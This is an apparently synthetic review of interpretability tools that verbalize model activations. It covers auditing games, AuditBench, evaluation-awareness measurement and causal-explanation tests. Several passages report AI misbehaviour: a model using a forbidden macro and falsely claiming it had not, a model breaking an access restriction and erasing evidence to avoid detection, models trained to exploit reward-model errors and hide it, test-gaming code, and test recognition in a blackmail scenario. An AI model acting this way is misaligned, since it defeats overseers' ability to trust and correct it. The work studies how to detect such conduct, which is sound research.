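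A reader can reach a correct answer in three ways. It can recover the text from the activation and work from that, which is text inversion. It can use its own knowledge of the world. Or it can extract something that the target model itself computed. An investigator wants the third, but a good benchmark score could come from any of them.

### Earlier benchmarks without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in September 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues applied this control to a benchmark that earlier researchers had used to support Patchscopes and LatentQA. They call a fact about a model "privileged" if you can get it from the model's internal state but not by prompting the model.

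The benchmark consists of simple facts, such as the currency of the United States. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B, processes a text that mentions the subject, and the reader must supply the missing fact from the activations. As a control, Li and colleagues gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama.

They also tested how much of the text the activations preserve. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens:

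| Question | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder | Llama with the text | Llama with the reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 31% | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Country a food comes from | 21% | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Position an athlete plays | 41% | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 73% | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Company that makes a product | 32% | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation of a star | 28% | 41% | 43% | 42% |
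| Average | 38% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The LatentQA decoder did better than the control on athletes and worse on food, and their averages were equal. With a different model, Ministral-8B, the control scored 68% and the decoder 61%. Patchscopes did much worse, although it received only one activation, while the decoder received one for every token.

The decoder must have used the activations to identify the country in the question, since it had no other source for that information. But it could have read "United States" from them and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the target model's activations represented the dollar.

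To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person had attributes typical for their name, and the LatentQA decoder named the person's country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. The decoder's answers then matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, so it was probably guessing from the names. When the attributes were invented too, the decoder and Patchscopes scored 0% on every question.

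The reverse test, in which the reader had learned the invented facts and the target model had not, is just as worrying. A faithful reader should have scored 0%, but the LatentQA decoder scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the decoder can't have got the invented words from a target model that had never encountered them.

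These were small models and early readers. Karvonen and colleagues' results with invented people suggest that a reader trained on a much broader mixture can sometimes recover facts stored only in the target model.

### Oracles and nearby words

Activation oracles train mostly on predicting nearby text, so *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tests them on tasks where recovering that text wouldn't help, such as the arithmetic problems that the oracle failed.

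In another test, Qwen3-32B judged everyday ethical disputes. The researchers chose cases where the model changed its answer when the user stated a preference, but its written reasoning defended the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle had to tell 10 influenced runs from 10 uninfluenced ones. Its best AUC was 0.60, slightly better than chance. A probe reached 0.77 on the same activations, but that score is inflated because the researchers measured it on the probe's own training data. With only 20 runs, the test could have missed a modest ability to detect the influence.

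The most direct test kept the words the same and changed the information the model was given. Some puzzles gave all the necessary facts, such as a swimming pool's length and width, and others left some out. The researchers picked 54 uninformative phrases, such as "No, because it's a", from the reasoning on the complete puzzles and inserted them into the reasoning on the incomplete ones. They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

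The oracle answered yes for 59% of the phrases in the complete puzzles and 57% in the incomplete ones, and its answer was the same in 53 of the 54 pairs. It never identified the missing fact. When the model used its own words at that point in an incomplete puzzle, the oracle answered yes 78% of the time. Its answers therefore seem to have depended more on the wording than on whether the puzzle contained all the facts the model needed.

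The oracle did a little better at explaining why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning. The researchers collected 2,300 such moments and judged about 10% of the oracle's answers correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

They then changed the model's earlier reasoning so that it reconsidered for a different reason, while leaving the words at the tested position unchanged. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it repeated a word from just before that position. In one case, the model originally checked 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the oracle mentioned algebraic identities. When the model checked the last digit instead, the oracle mentioned that, but the words "units digit" had just appeared in the text.

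An oracle can also answer correctly from its own knowledge. Qwen3 often lies about topics that the Chinese government censors, and the researchers asked an oracle whether the model was hiding something. The oracle detected the censorship in 5 of 9 trials with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. It started as a copy of Qwen3, so it had already learned the facts, and its training as an oracle seems to have weakened the tendency to conceal them. The ICML 2026 version of this work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check.

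Oracles did better than the text alone in some tests. In one, an oracle picked the correct reason for a change of mind from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at that position. The test had only 15 questions, so the gap is about three answers.

In a clearer case, the researchers steered a model by adding a weak "pirate" vector to its activations, then asked it about its day. The reply looked normal, and a language model that read it detected nothing unusual, but the oracle, which read the activations, described the steered model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea".

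However, the researchers had put it there themselves. They suggest that fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may similarly add much the same vector whatever the model is doing. If so, an oracle that finds secrets in specially trained models may do worse on ordinary ones, where nobody has added such a strong signal.

### When descriptions beat the text

The strongest evidence that descriptions can tell an investigator more than the text does comes from Bazzani and Mossing. They looked for facts that would help a model predict the next word but that a chatbot doesn't normally learn to state. For example, a model can better predict what an English learner will write if it has inferred the learner's first language.

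They used three sets of documents:

- 901 blog posts by authors in their teens, their twenties, or aged 30 and over.
- 996 prose excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920.
- 849 English essays by speakers of nine first languages.

They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B then guessed the attribute under 32 wordings of the question, once from the document and once from NLA descriptions of its own activations. Its guesses from the descriptions were more accurate for almost every wording.

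This result is striking because the descriptions came from the same model processing the same documents. Bazzani and Mossing take it as evidence of latent knowledge, meaning that Qwen represents these facts while processing the text but can't or won't report them when asked. Part of the gain could instead come from repeated attempts, since the NLA described four to eight positions in each document eight times each, giving Qwen 32 to 64 attempted interpretations to draw on. The verbalizer was also trained on summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and may have learned to draw some of these inferences itself.

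Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so someone who wants to know when a book was written should give Opus the book and skip the activations. No stronger model is available when the target is itself the strongest, but these three attributes can't be used to test whether an NLA would help then, because Opus can already report them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest finding new attributes that the stronger model can't reliably state.

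Opus's inferences also don't show what Qwen represented. Opus might correctly infer that an essay's author speaks Thai even if Qwen hadn't represented that fact. An investigator who wants to know whether Qwen treated Thai speakers differently would need evidence about Qwen itself. The test doesn't directly provide this either, because it compares the descriptions with the author's real first language rather than with an independent measure of what Qwen represented.

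The text is harder to improve on when the question is about behavior. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which adding the output of NLAs and other readers to the transcript did not improve predictions of how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior.

They also tested whether descriptions reveal that a model's activations represent information as made up. They wrote 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up a license record, that were impossible because a necessary tool was broken. They kept the cases where Qwen reliably invented the missing information and didn't admit it. Some descriptions of the invented passages suggested invention, with phrases such as "mock license records". About 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts did so by the same standard.

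A careful reader could find these inventions in the transcript by noticing that the tool never returned the information. The description helps an investigator judge whether the model made an honest mistake or represented its own answer as fake. The results varied widely between training runs, so Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

### Does the model think it is being tested?

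Developers test models in staged situations and hope they will behave the same way in real ones. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual and may not mention its suspicion. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description from that run included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

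Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A grading model checked whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as "aware" if even one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

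Nobody can look up what Opus 4.6 really believed, so the researchers changed things that should make the model more or less suspicious and checked whether the measure rose or fell as expected.

They first compared tests with real use. In 50 transcripts from Anthropic staff using Claude Code, a coding tool, the measure flagged 2 (4%), and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this rate as a rough noise level. Of 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, 10 had a rate above 5%. On 7 of those 10, the model never stated suspicion. It stated suspicion more than 5% of the time only on the blackmail test.

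The 5% threshold is not very reliable, because a count of 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 14%. An evaluation that scored just above 5% might not differ from ordinary use.

For the second manipulation, steering, the researchers built a vector from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't say so. On all six evaluations where they tried both directions, adding the vector raised measured awareness and subtracting the vector lowered it. These evaluations included tests on which the model never mentioned being tested.

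For the third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. One chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

Two of these manipulations change the text, so text inversion could explain part of the results. Some of the flagged descriptions just named the benchmark, such as "consistent with swebench task format". A language model could often recognize a famous benchmark from the question alone, so these descriptions don't show that Opus 4.6 had recognized it. Steering is better evidence because the prompts stay the same. But as with the pirate vector, detecting what the researchers added doesn't show that the NLA can detect a suspicion that arises naturally.

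Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to use an NLA instead of simply asking the model afterward whether the transcript came from a test. Given the full transcript, the model might notice clues that it missed while responding, whereas the verbalizer gets only one activation and has less to reason from. A deceptive model might also lie in its answer, while the verbalizer is trained to describe the activation. They argue for these advantages but don't measure them, and they note that probes might work too.

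The percentages are also not calibrated, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model gives a 20% probability to being in a test, or that it suspects a test in 20% of transcripts. Because one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, the score is very sensitive to rare errors. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, this rule would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. With a 1% chance, it would wrongly flag about 40%.

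The measure can also miss real suspicion. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model stated it outright. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and a random sample of 50 tokens usually missed the sentence where the model mentioned its suspicion. The suspicion didn't appear even in descriptions of neighboring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

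### An auditing game

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues created a well-known example in 2025 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 supposed errors in reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. The paper claimed, for instance, that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so.

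Trenton Bricken and colleagues later had AI agents investigate this model. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data that left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data, which wouldn't help an investigator who doesn't have the relevant data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on general text only and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could also talk to the model and, in some conditions, search its training data. To succeed, the agent had to show in its final report that the model knew it was exploiting known errors in reward models, not just find the odd recipes.

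| Training data the agent could search | Adding the NLA | Adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| Initial training data, including the invented documents | No benefit, as search alone worked well | No reliable improvement |
| Initial and later training data | Higher win rate | No reliable improvement |

In a typical win without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed unexpected chocolate in the response and ran the NLA on it. Some descriptions, most often those of the token that opens the assistant's turn, described the behavior as an example of "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the various behaviors.

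The agents sometimes did worse when they had more training data to search. With only the initial data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the later part, where they expected the cause to be. In that case, the NLA helped by pointing them to the right idea.

The win rates need careful interpretation. The researchers adapted a grading rubric from Bricken and colleagues, adding a clause that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, which the old version had undervalued. The addition was reasonable, but it favors agents with tools like the NLA. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that agents found.

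The verbalizer may not have read the idea of reward-model errors from the activations. It started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights contained some knowledge of the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLA training seems to have drawn out this knowledge. The activations probably mattered too, because NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular behaviors but not reward models.

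For an audit, it may not matter much where the information in a description comes from. The investigator wants to know what the model learned, and a description that reveals it is useful either way. The source matters a great deal for a rationale, because knowledge from the verbalizer's weights doesn't show what influenced a particular recipe.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one flawed model can't show whether it works in general. For *AuditBench* (February 2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. For each behavior, they trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behavior. They then trained each model not to confess, either by showing it good evasive answers or by using KTO, which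 also penalized confessions.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone.

The best tools didn't use activations. They had a second language model write many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. The agent's success rate rose to 58.0% with a tool that had the target model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. It was 53.2% with one that had the target model write the user's next message, and 51.6% with one in which the agent's helper supplied the opening words of the target model's reply.

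Five tools read or changed activations: an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. The easiest models to audit were those trained on documents and the first method of resisting confession. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same method, and they lowered the rate on the KTO models by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

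Of the tools that used activations, the oracle and one kind of steering did best, each beating plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviors. The SAE and the logit lens helped little. Steering models toward honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

Activation tools could still help a lot in a particular case. One model expressed skepticism about AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with plain conversation, 8 with the SAE and 14 with the oracle, but it also found it in 15 with either of two prompting tools. Another behavior was giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. None of the activation tools helped the agent find it, but having the model write user messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The model wrote these messages in the voice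 of people who claimed to work at Anthropic.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that good evidence often didn't lead the agent to a correct guess, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The SAE returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

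A better agent might have solved that case with the same tool, so the benchmark measures how well tools and agents work together. The activation oracle and the SAE also ran on 50 general questions, whereas the agents with NLAs could examine a response that already looked suspicious. AuditBench came out three months before Anthropic's NLA paper and did not include NLAs, so it doesn't show how NLAs compare with the prompting tools.

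The models may also be unusually easy to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations. A flaw that develops gradually over ordinary training may leave less obvious signs, and the activation tools already struggled with the harder models here.

### Unexpected replies in Russian

One of the best examples of a description leading to a discovery comes from a real audit. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on the transcripts before they had a specific theory of the cause.

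In one transcript, the descriptions called the user a Russian speaker long before the reply began. "Russian" appeared in the descriptions even before the prompt mentioned vodka, a possible clue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

They then counted references to languages in the descriptions of five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, references to the language of the reply appeared well before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

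The model seemed to keep treating the user's "real" language as something other than English. This suggested that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to search English prompts for signs of a hidden native language. The researchers searched the training data for such examples and found them.

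The text alone showed that the model had switched languages, and someone might have guessed that the training data was the cause. The descriptions also indicated that the model had settled on a language early, before any plausible clue appeared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought to ask an oracle about this. They also point out that if asked whether the user was Russian, an oracle might have guessed yes, whereas nothing had suggested "Russian" to the NLA.

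The faulty examples are better evidence than the descriptions, because anyone with access to the data can check them. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the behavior.

### Use in audits and monitoring

Anthropic has used NLAs in several other investigations. In one training run, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its code stating that it hadn't. The code alone showed that the statement was false, but the NLA's descriptions added a possible motive. They referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its output. Bazzani and Mossing describe another case, in which an early version of the same model broke through an access restriction and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection.

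These claims about motives are harder to check than the faulty training data. A language model might produce similar claims after reading the same transcript, so a text-only control would be especially useful here.

Continuous monitoring also requires a lot of compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes and SAEs need much less compute to run at scale.

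Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the computation needed by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging helped reveal invented information as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage, because the signal was present throughout that passage. It made secret words harder to find because they showed up mostly at the start of the model's reply. An investigator would therefore need some idea of how long a signal lasts before choosing how much text to average.

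The case for reading activations gets stronger as models write down less of their reasoning. In the December 2026 update on his team's priorities, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In such cases, a text-only control has less information, though it still has the prompt and the model's actions.

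Lindsey writes that recent investigations of Claude's misbehavior, including attacks on real computer systems, often depended on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but his team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

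## Do the descriptions name what caused the decision?

A description can be true and add something to the text without giving the reason for a decision. "A late refund request in casual language" names two properties of the kettle message, but only the casual language led to the refusal. To learn this, someone has to edit the message and see which edits change the model's answer.

Researchers can also use edits to score explanations. Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model would do on edited inputs. An observer who knows that casual writing caused the refusal should expect a formal version of the message to succeed, and should expect changing "45 days" to "12 days" to make no difference. Scoring explanations this way requires many decisions for which researchers know the effects of edits. They have usually obtained these decisions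 by planting hints in exam questions, so they knew the likely cause from the start.

### Finding causes in ordinary conversations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behavior in ordinary conversations and investigates it by editing the prompt. The evaluation started from 4,714 prompts, mostly from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The target model answered each one 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers, picked out unexpected behavior that occurred at least 30% of the time, and wrote a yes-or-no question to detect it.

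An agent based on the same model then tried 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target model wrote 30 new answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the yes-or-no question about each one. A judge model scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation, and the researchers kept investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10.

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30.

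Further edits supported the idea that the parameter names were misleading the model. The error rate was about 57% with the names "upper" and "lower" and about 20% with "range" and "offset". Showing the function without the rest of the script left the rate at about 93%. Adding a comment explaining what the two parameters do lowered it only to about 73%.

Each investigation supplied up to four claims for the test. Each claim states that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. For example, a claim that renaming the parameters would matter is true, because renaming them changed the error rate by 83 points. A claim that removing the rest of the script would matter is false. The false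 claims are plausible because the agent had chosen to try each of these edits.

The labels come from the measured changes, not from the agent's explanation, which may be partly wrong. The researchers also filtered out claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once and effects that did not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

### No improvement over the transcript

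A second model, the predictor, then received a conversation and one claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query a tool up to five times. The tool was an activation oracle, an NLA that described up to 32 positions per query, or an SAE that listed the 15 strongest features at each of up to 32 positions. The table gives the AUC for three predictors:

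| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA.

Karvonen and colleagues checked whether they had used the tools badly. When they varied the number of queries and positions, the change in Opus's AUC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, and for conversations under 800 tokens they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, but neither helped. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 claims about Gemma before filtering.

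The transcript could be misleading too. When Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14, it chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 answers, and its written reasoning cited the show's fame. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in 4 of 30 answers.

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. In more than 80% of these changes, it switched to saying that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The descriptions made Opus more skeptical of edits in general but didn't help it tell which ones mattered.

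### Why the descriptions did not help

The descriptions almost always covered both what the edit changed and the behavior, but they rarely connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims whose edit changed Gemma's behavior, so there was a causal link to report. A judge model found that the descriptions explicitly stated that link for 3 of them, or 0.6%. When the judge read the descriptions of every token instead of only those the predictor had chosen, the figure rose to 1.2%.

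Vaguer clues were common. Another judge found at least one description supporting the proposed link for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. Alone, these clues predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript's prediction changed the AUC by only 0.001, so they seem to repeat information already in the transcript.

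Descriptions did help in some cases. Gemma had explained an odd expression in a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization, but it was an artifact of the decompiler that had reconstructed the code. Opus first predicted that the mistake depended on the surrounding decompiler output. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned preventing optimization and never mentioned decompilers, which suggested a memorized association. Opus revised its prediction, and Gemma did make the same mistake when it was given the expression alone.

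In another case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set for their channels, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and Gemma had copied it. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned listing famous streamers. The descriptions lowered Opus's probability, from 56% to 32%, that changing the default would matter, but changing it eliminated the behavior.

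Similar tools have helped audit fine-tuned models, where a hidden word or theme stands out because nothing in the prompt explains it. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of a decision is usually something in the prompt. The descriptions mention many things from the prompt, so an investigator has to work out which of them mattered.

Researchers often recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses that other methods can test. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator. The correct answer was 491, the calculator returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this account.

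Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such hypotheses required an NLA. They described four behaviors from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work without giving the causes, and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses. In the calculator case, each model ranked the reported cause first in all 10 attempts. For the unexpected replies in Russian, Opus 4.1 had the reported cause among its first three guesses in all 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did in 6 of 10. Karvonen and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have included telling details. But if a model can list the likely causes unaided, the harder task is choosing among them, and the tools did not help with that.

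### The limits of read-only tools

Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change them. A predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment rather than predicting its result, and one that could steer the model would nearly be doing the same. This rule excludes some of the strongest methods for finding causes. It also leaves the best achievable score unknown, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

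Anyone with access to the model could try these edits, so doing well on the test would not by itself make a tool useful. The test is a substitute for questions that no clean edit can answer, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a model's behavior. The tools might do better on those questions, but their failure on this test is a reason for caution.

The link between a cause and its effect may lie in the model's weights, which determine what the model would do with a different activation, rather than in the activations themselves. Or the activations may contain the link, but current tools fail to report it. Karvonen and colleagues consider both possibilities and suggest training the existing tools on CHIVE's data.

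### Did a hint change the answer?

Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) examined a narrower version of this question while training their own NLAs. They gave 31 exam questions in a row to Qwen3-8B. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If Qwen chose the marked option in the last question, but chose the correct one after they removed the square, they counted the answer as influenced by the square. If it gave the same wrong answer either way, they counted it as not influenced.

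They collected 438 cases of each type, matched for difficulty, and dropped questions on which Qwen answered inconsistently. Claude Opus 4.8 read the NLA's description of the activation at the last square, along with 48 labeled descriptions from other cases, and estimated the probability that the hint had influenced Qwen. The earlier test with black squares was about a fact in the text, whether the squares marked right or wrong answers, while this one is about what Qwen would have done without the square.

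Scores stayed flat after the first 100 iterations of training, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the NLA raised them substantially. They cite the CHIVE result and suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would do on a different prompt. The NLA's descriptions may therefore already include all the relevant information the activations contain.

The choice of position may also matter, because Qwen had not yet begun its answer when it processed the last square. Whether Qwen followed the hint may have depended on computations at later positions, and the activation at the square can't contain their results. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, a personal research post by jaisood, reports a similar gap: descriptions can mention an influence but do not indicate whether it changed the outcome.

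### Reasoning behind immediate answers

A model that must answer a math problem immediately has to do all its reasoning internally. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, tested whether NLAs reveal that reasoning. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B about 900 competition problems and used the released NLAs to describe each model's activation at the last token before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 graded whether each description showed a method, intermediate values and a coherent route to the answer.

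One of the clearest descriptions came from Gemma. The problem was to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), which is (9 + 5)/(6 + 1) = 14/7 = 2. The description mentioned the formula, the value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some irrelevant material. Most descriptions were less coherent. They often included the model's answer but seldom singled it out from other numbers. Hu and Greenblatt conclude that the NLAs can "possibly, but definitely not reliably" reveal such reasoning.

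Even a coherent description might be a guess. The verbalizer may recover the general problem and the likely answer from the activation, then invent steps that connect them. It would be evidence against guessing if the real descriptions reproduced the activation better than invented reasoning could reasonably achieve, but Hu and Greenblatt found that they did not. The reconstructions were also poor on this material. For Qwen2.5-7B, they contained almost no information about the key number in a problem.

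The most interesting mistake involved a problem that asked for the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description referred to Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes. The smallest is 561, so the description could explain the answer, but Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without it. When Hu and Greenblatt gave Gemma the problem and the answer and asked it to make up 10 descriptions, 3 of them mentioned Carmichael.

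Only 2 of the 763 descriptions of Gemma's wrong answers gave a reasonably clear indication of a specific mistake. Opus also guessed the causes of Gemma's errors twice, once with the descriptions and once without. In 61% of cases, judges agreed unanimously that the two guesses were definitely the same. In the other cases, the descriptions may have added information or misled Opus.

The problems were also hard for the models. Gemma answered only 15% of them correctly, and only 45 of the 123 easiest, so many of its answers may have been guesses with no reasoning for an NLA to find.

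An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave clearer accounts, but Hu and Greenblatt suspected that it was solving the problems itself. When it could read the activations over the problem text, it sometimes wrote out a solution to a problem that Qwen3-8B had got completely wrong. Bazzani and Mossing's test on math problems has a similar weakness. A good guess would pass because the test accepts any technique that is plausible given the problem and the answer.

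### Steering with an edited description

The best evidence that descriptions are connected to causes comes from interventions, which CHIVE's rules exclude. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 with edited descriptions, they started from the difference between two reconstructions:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They then added this difference to the target model's own activation h:

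h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push relative to the length of the activation. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, Δ is (0, 0.2) and α is 0.5, then h′ = (3, 4) + 0.5 × 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 6.5). Subtracting the two reconstructions cancels the errors they share, and adding the result to h keeps the information in h that the description left out.

In the "mouse" experiment, the "rabbit" rhyme disappeared at steering strengths of 0.5 and above, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the original activation with one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier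 work had located the planning.

The result for Opus could simply be because a vector made from the word "mouse" encourages the model to write "mouse". The experiment with the formula that rewarded even numbers avoids this problem, because the edit changed only "reward" to "penalty". The researchers averaged the differences from five descriptions and added the result at a single token, at the end of the formula. The model gave more odd numbers, and all its replies were still numbers.

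A random vector had less effect, so disturbance at that token can't by itself explain why the model abandoned its usual answer. But a random vector probably doesn't resemble anything the reconstructor produces, so this control doesn't test whether other edited descriptions would have worked as well.

Hu and Greenblatt tried that stricter control on their math problems. Changing the Carmichael description to one about powers of two led Gemma to the correct answer, 6. But across 65 promising problems, editing out the apparent mistake corrected 11 answers, while using a vector made for a different, randomly chosen problem corrected 10. Most of these corrections seem to have come from disturbing the activation rather than from fixing the mistake named in the description.

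### A close reconstruction may not reproduce the behavior

An NLA's training rewards it for getting close to the original activation, but some parts of an activation affect the output much more than others. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this difference can matter, though its method doesn't use text descriptions.

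They gave two models stories about moral disputes and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Some prompts also included the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." To isolate its effect, they held the model's response fixed and compared the next-token probabilities at each position with and without that sentence. They then trained a small network to edit the activations at the middle layer so that a run with one prompt would resemble a run with the other.

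They trained one version to match the activations from the other run and another to match its output probabilities. The score is the share of the original gap in the outputs that the edits removed:

recovery = 1 − (remaining gap / original gap)

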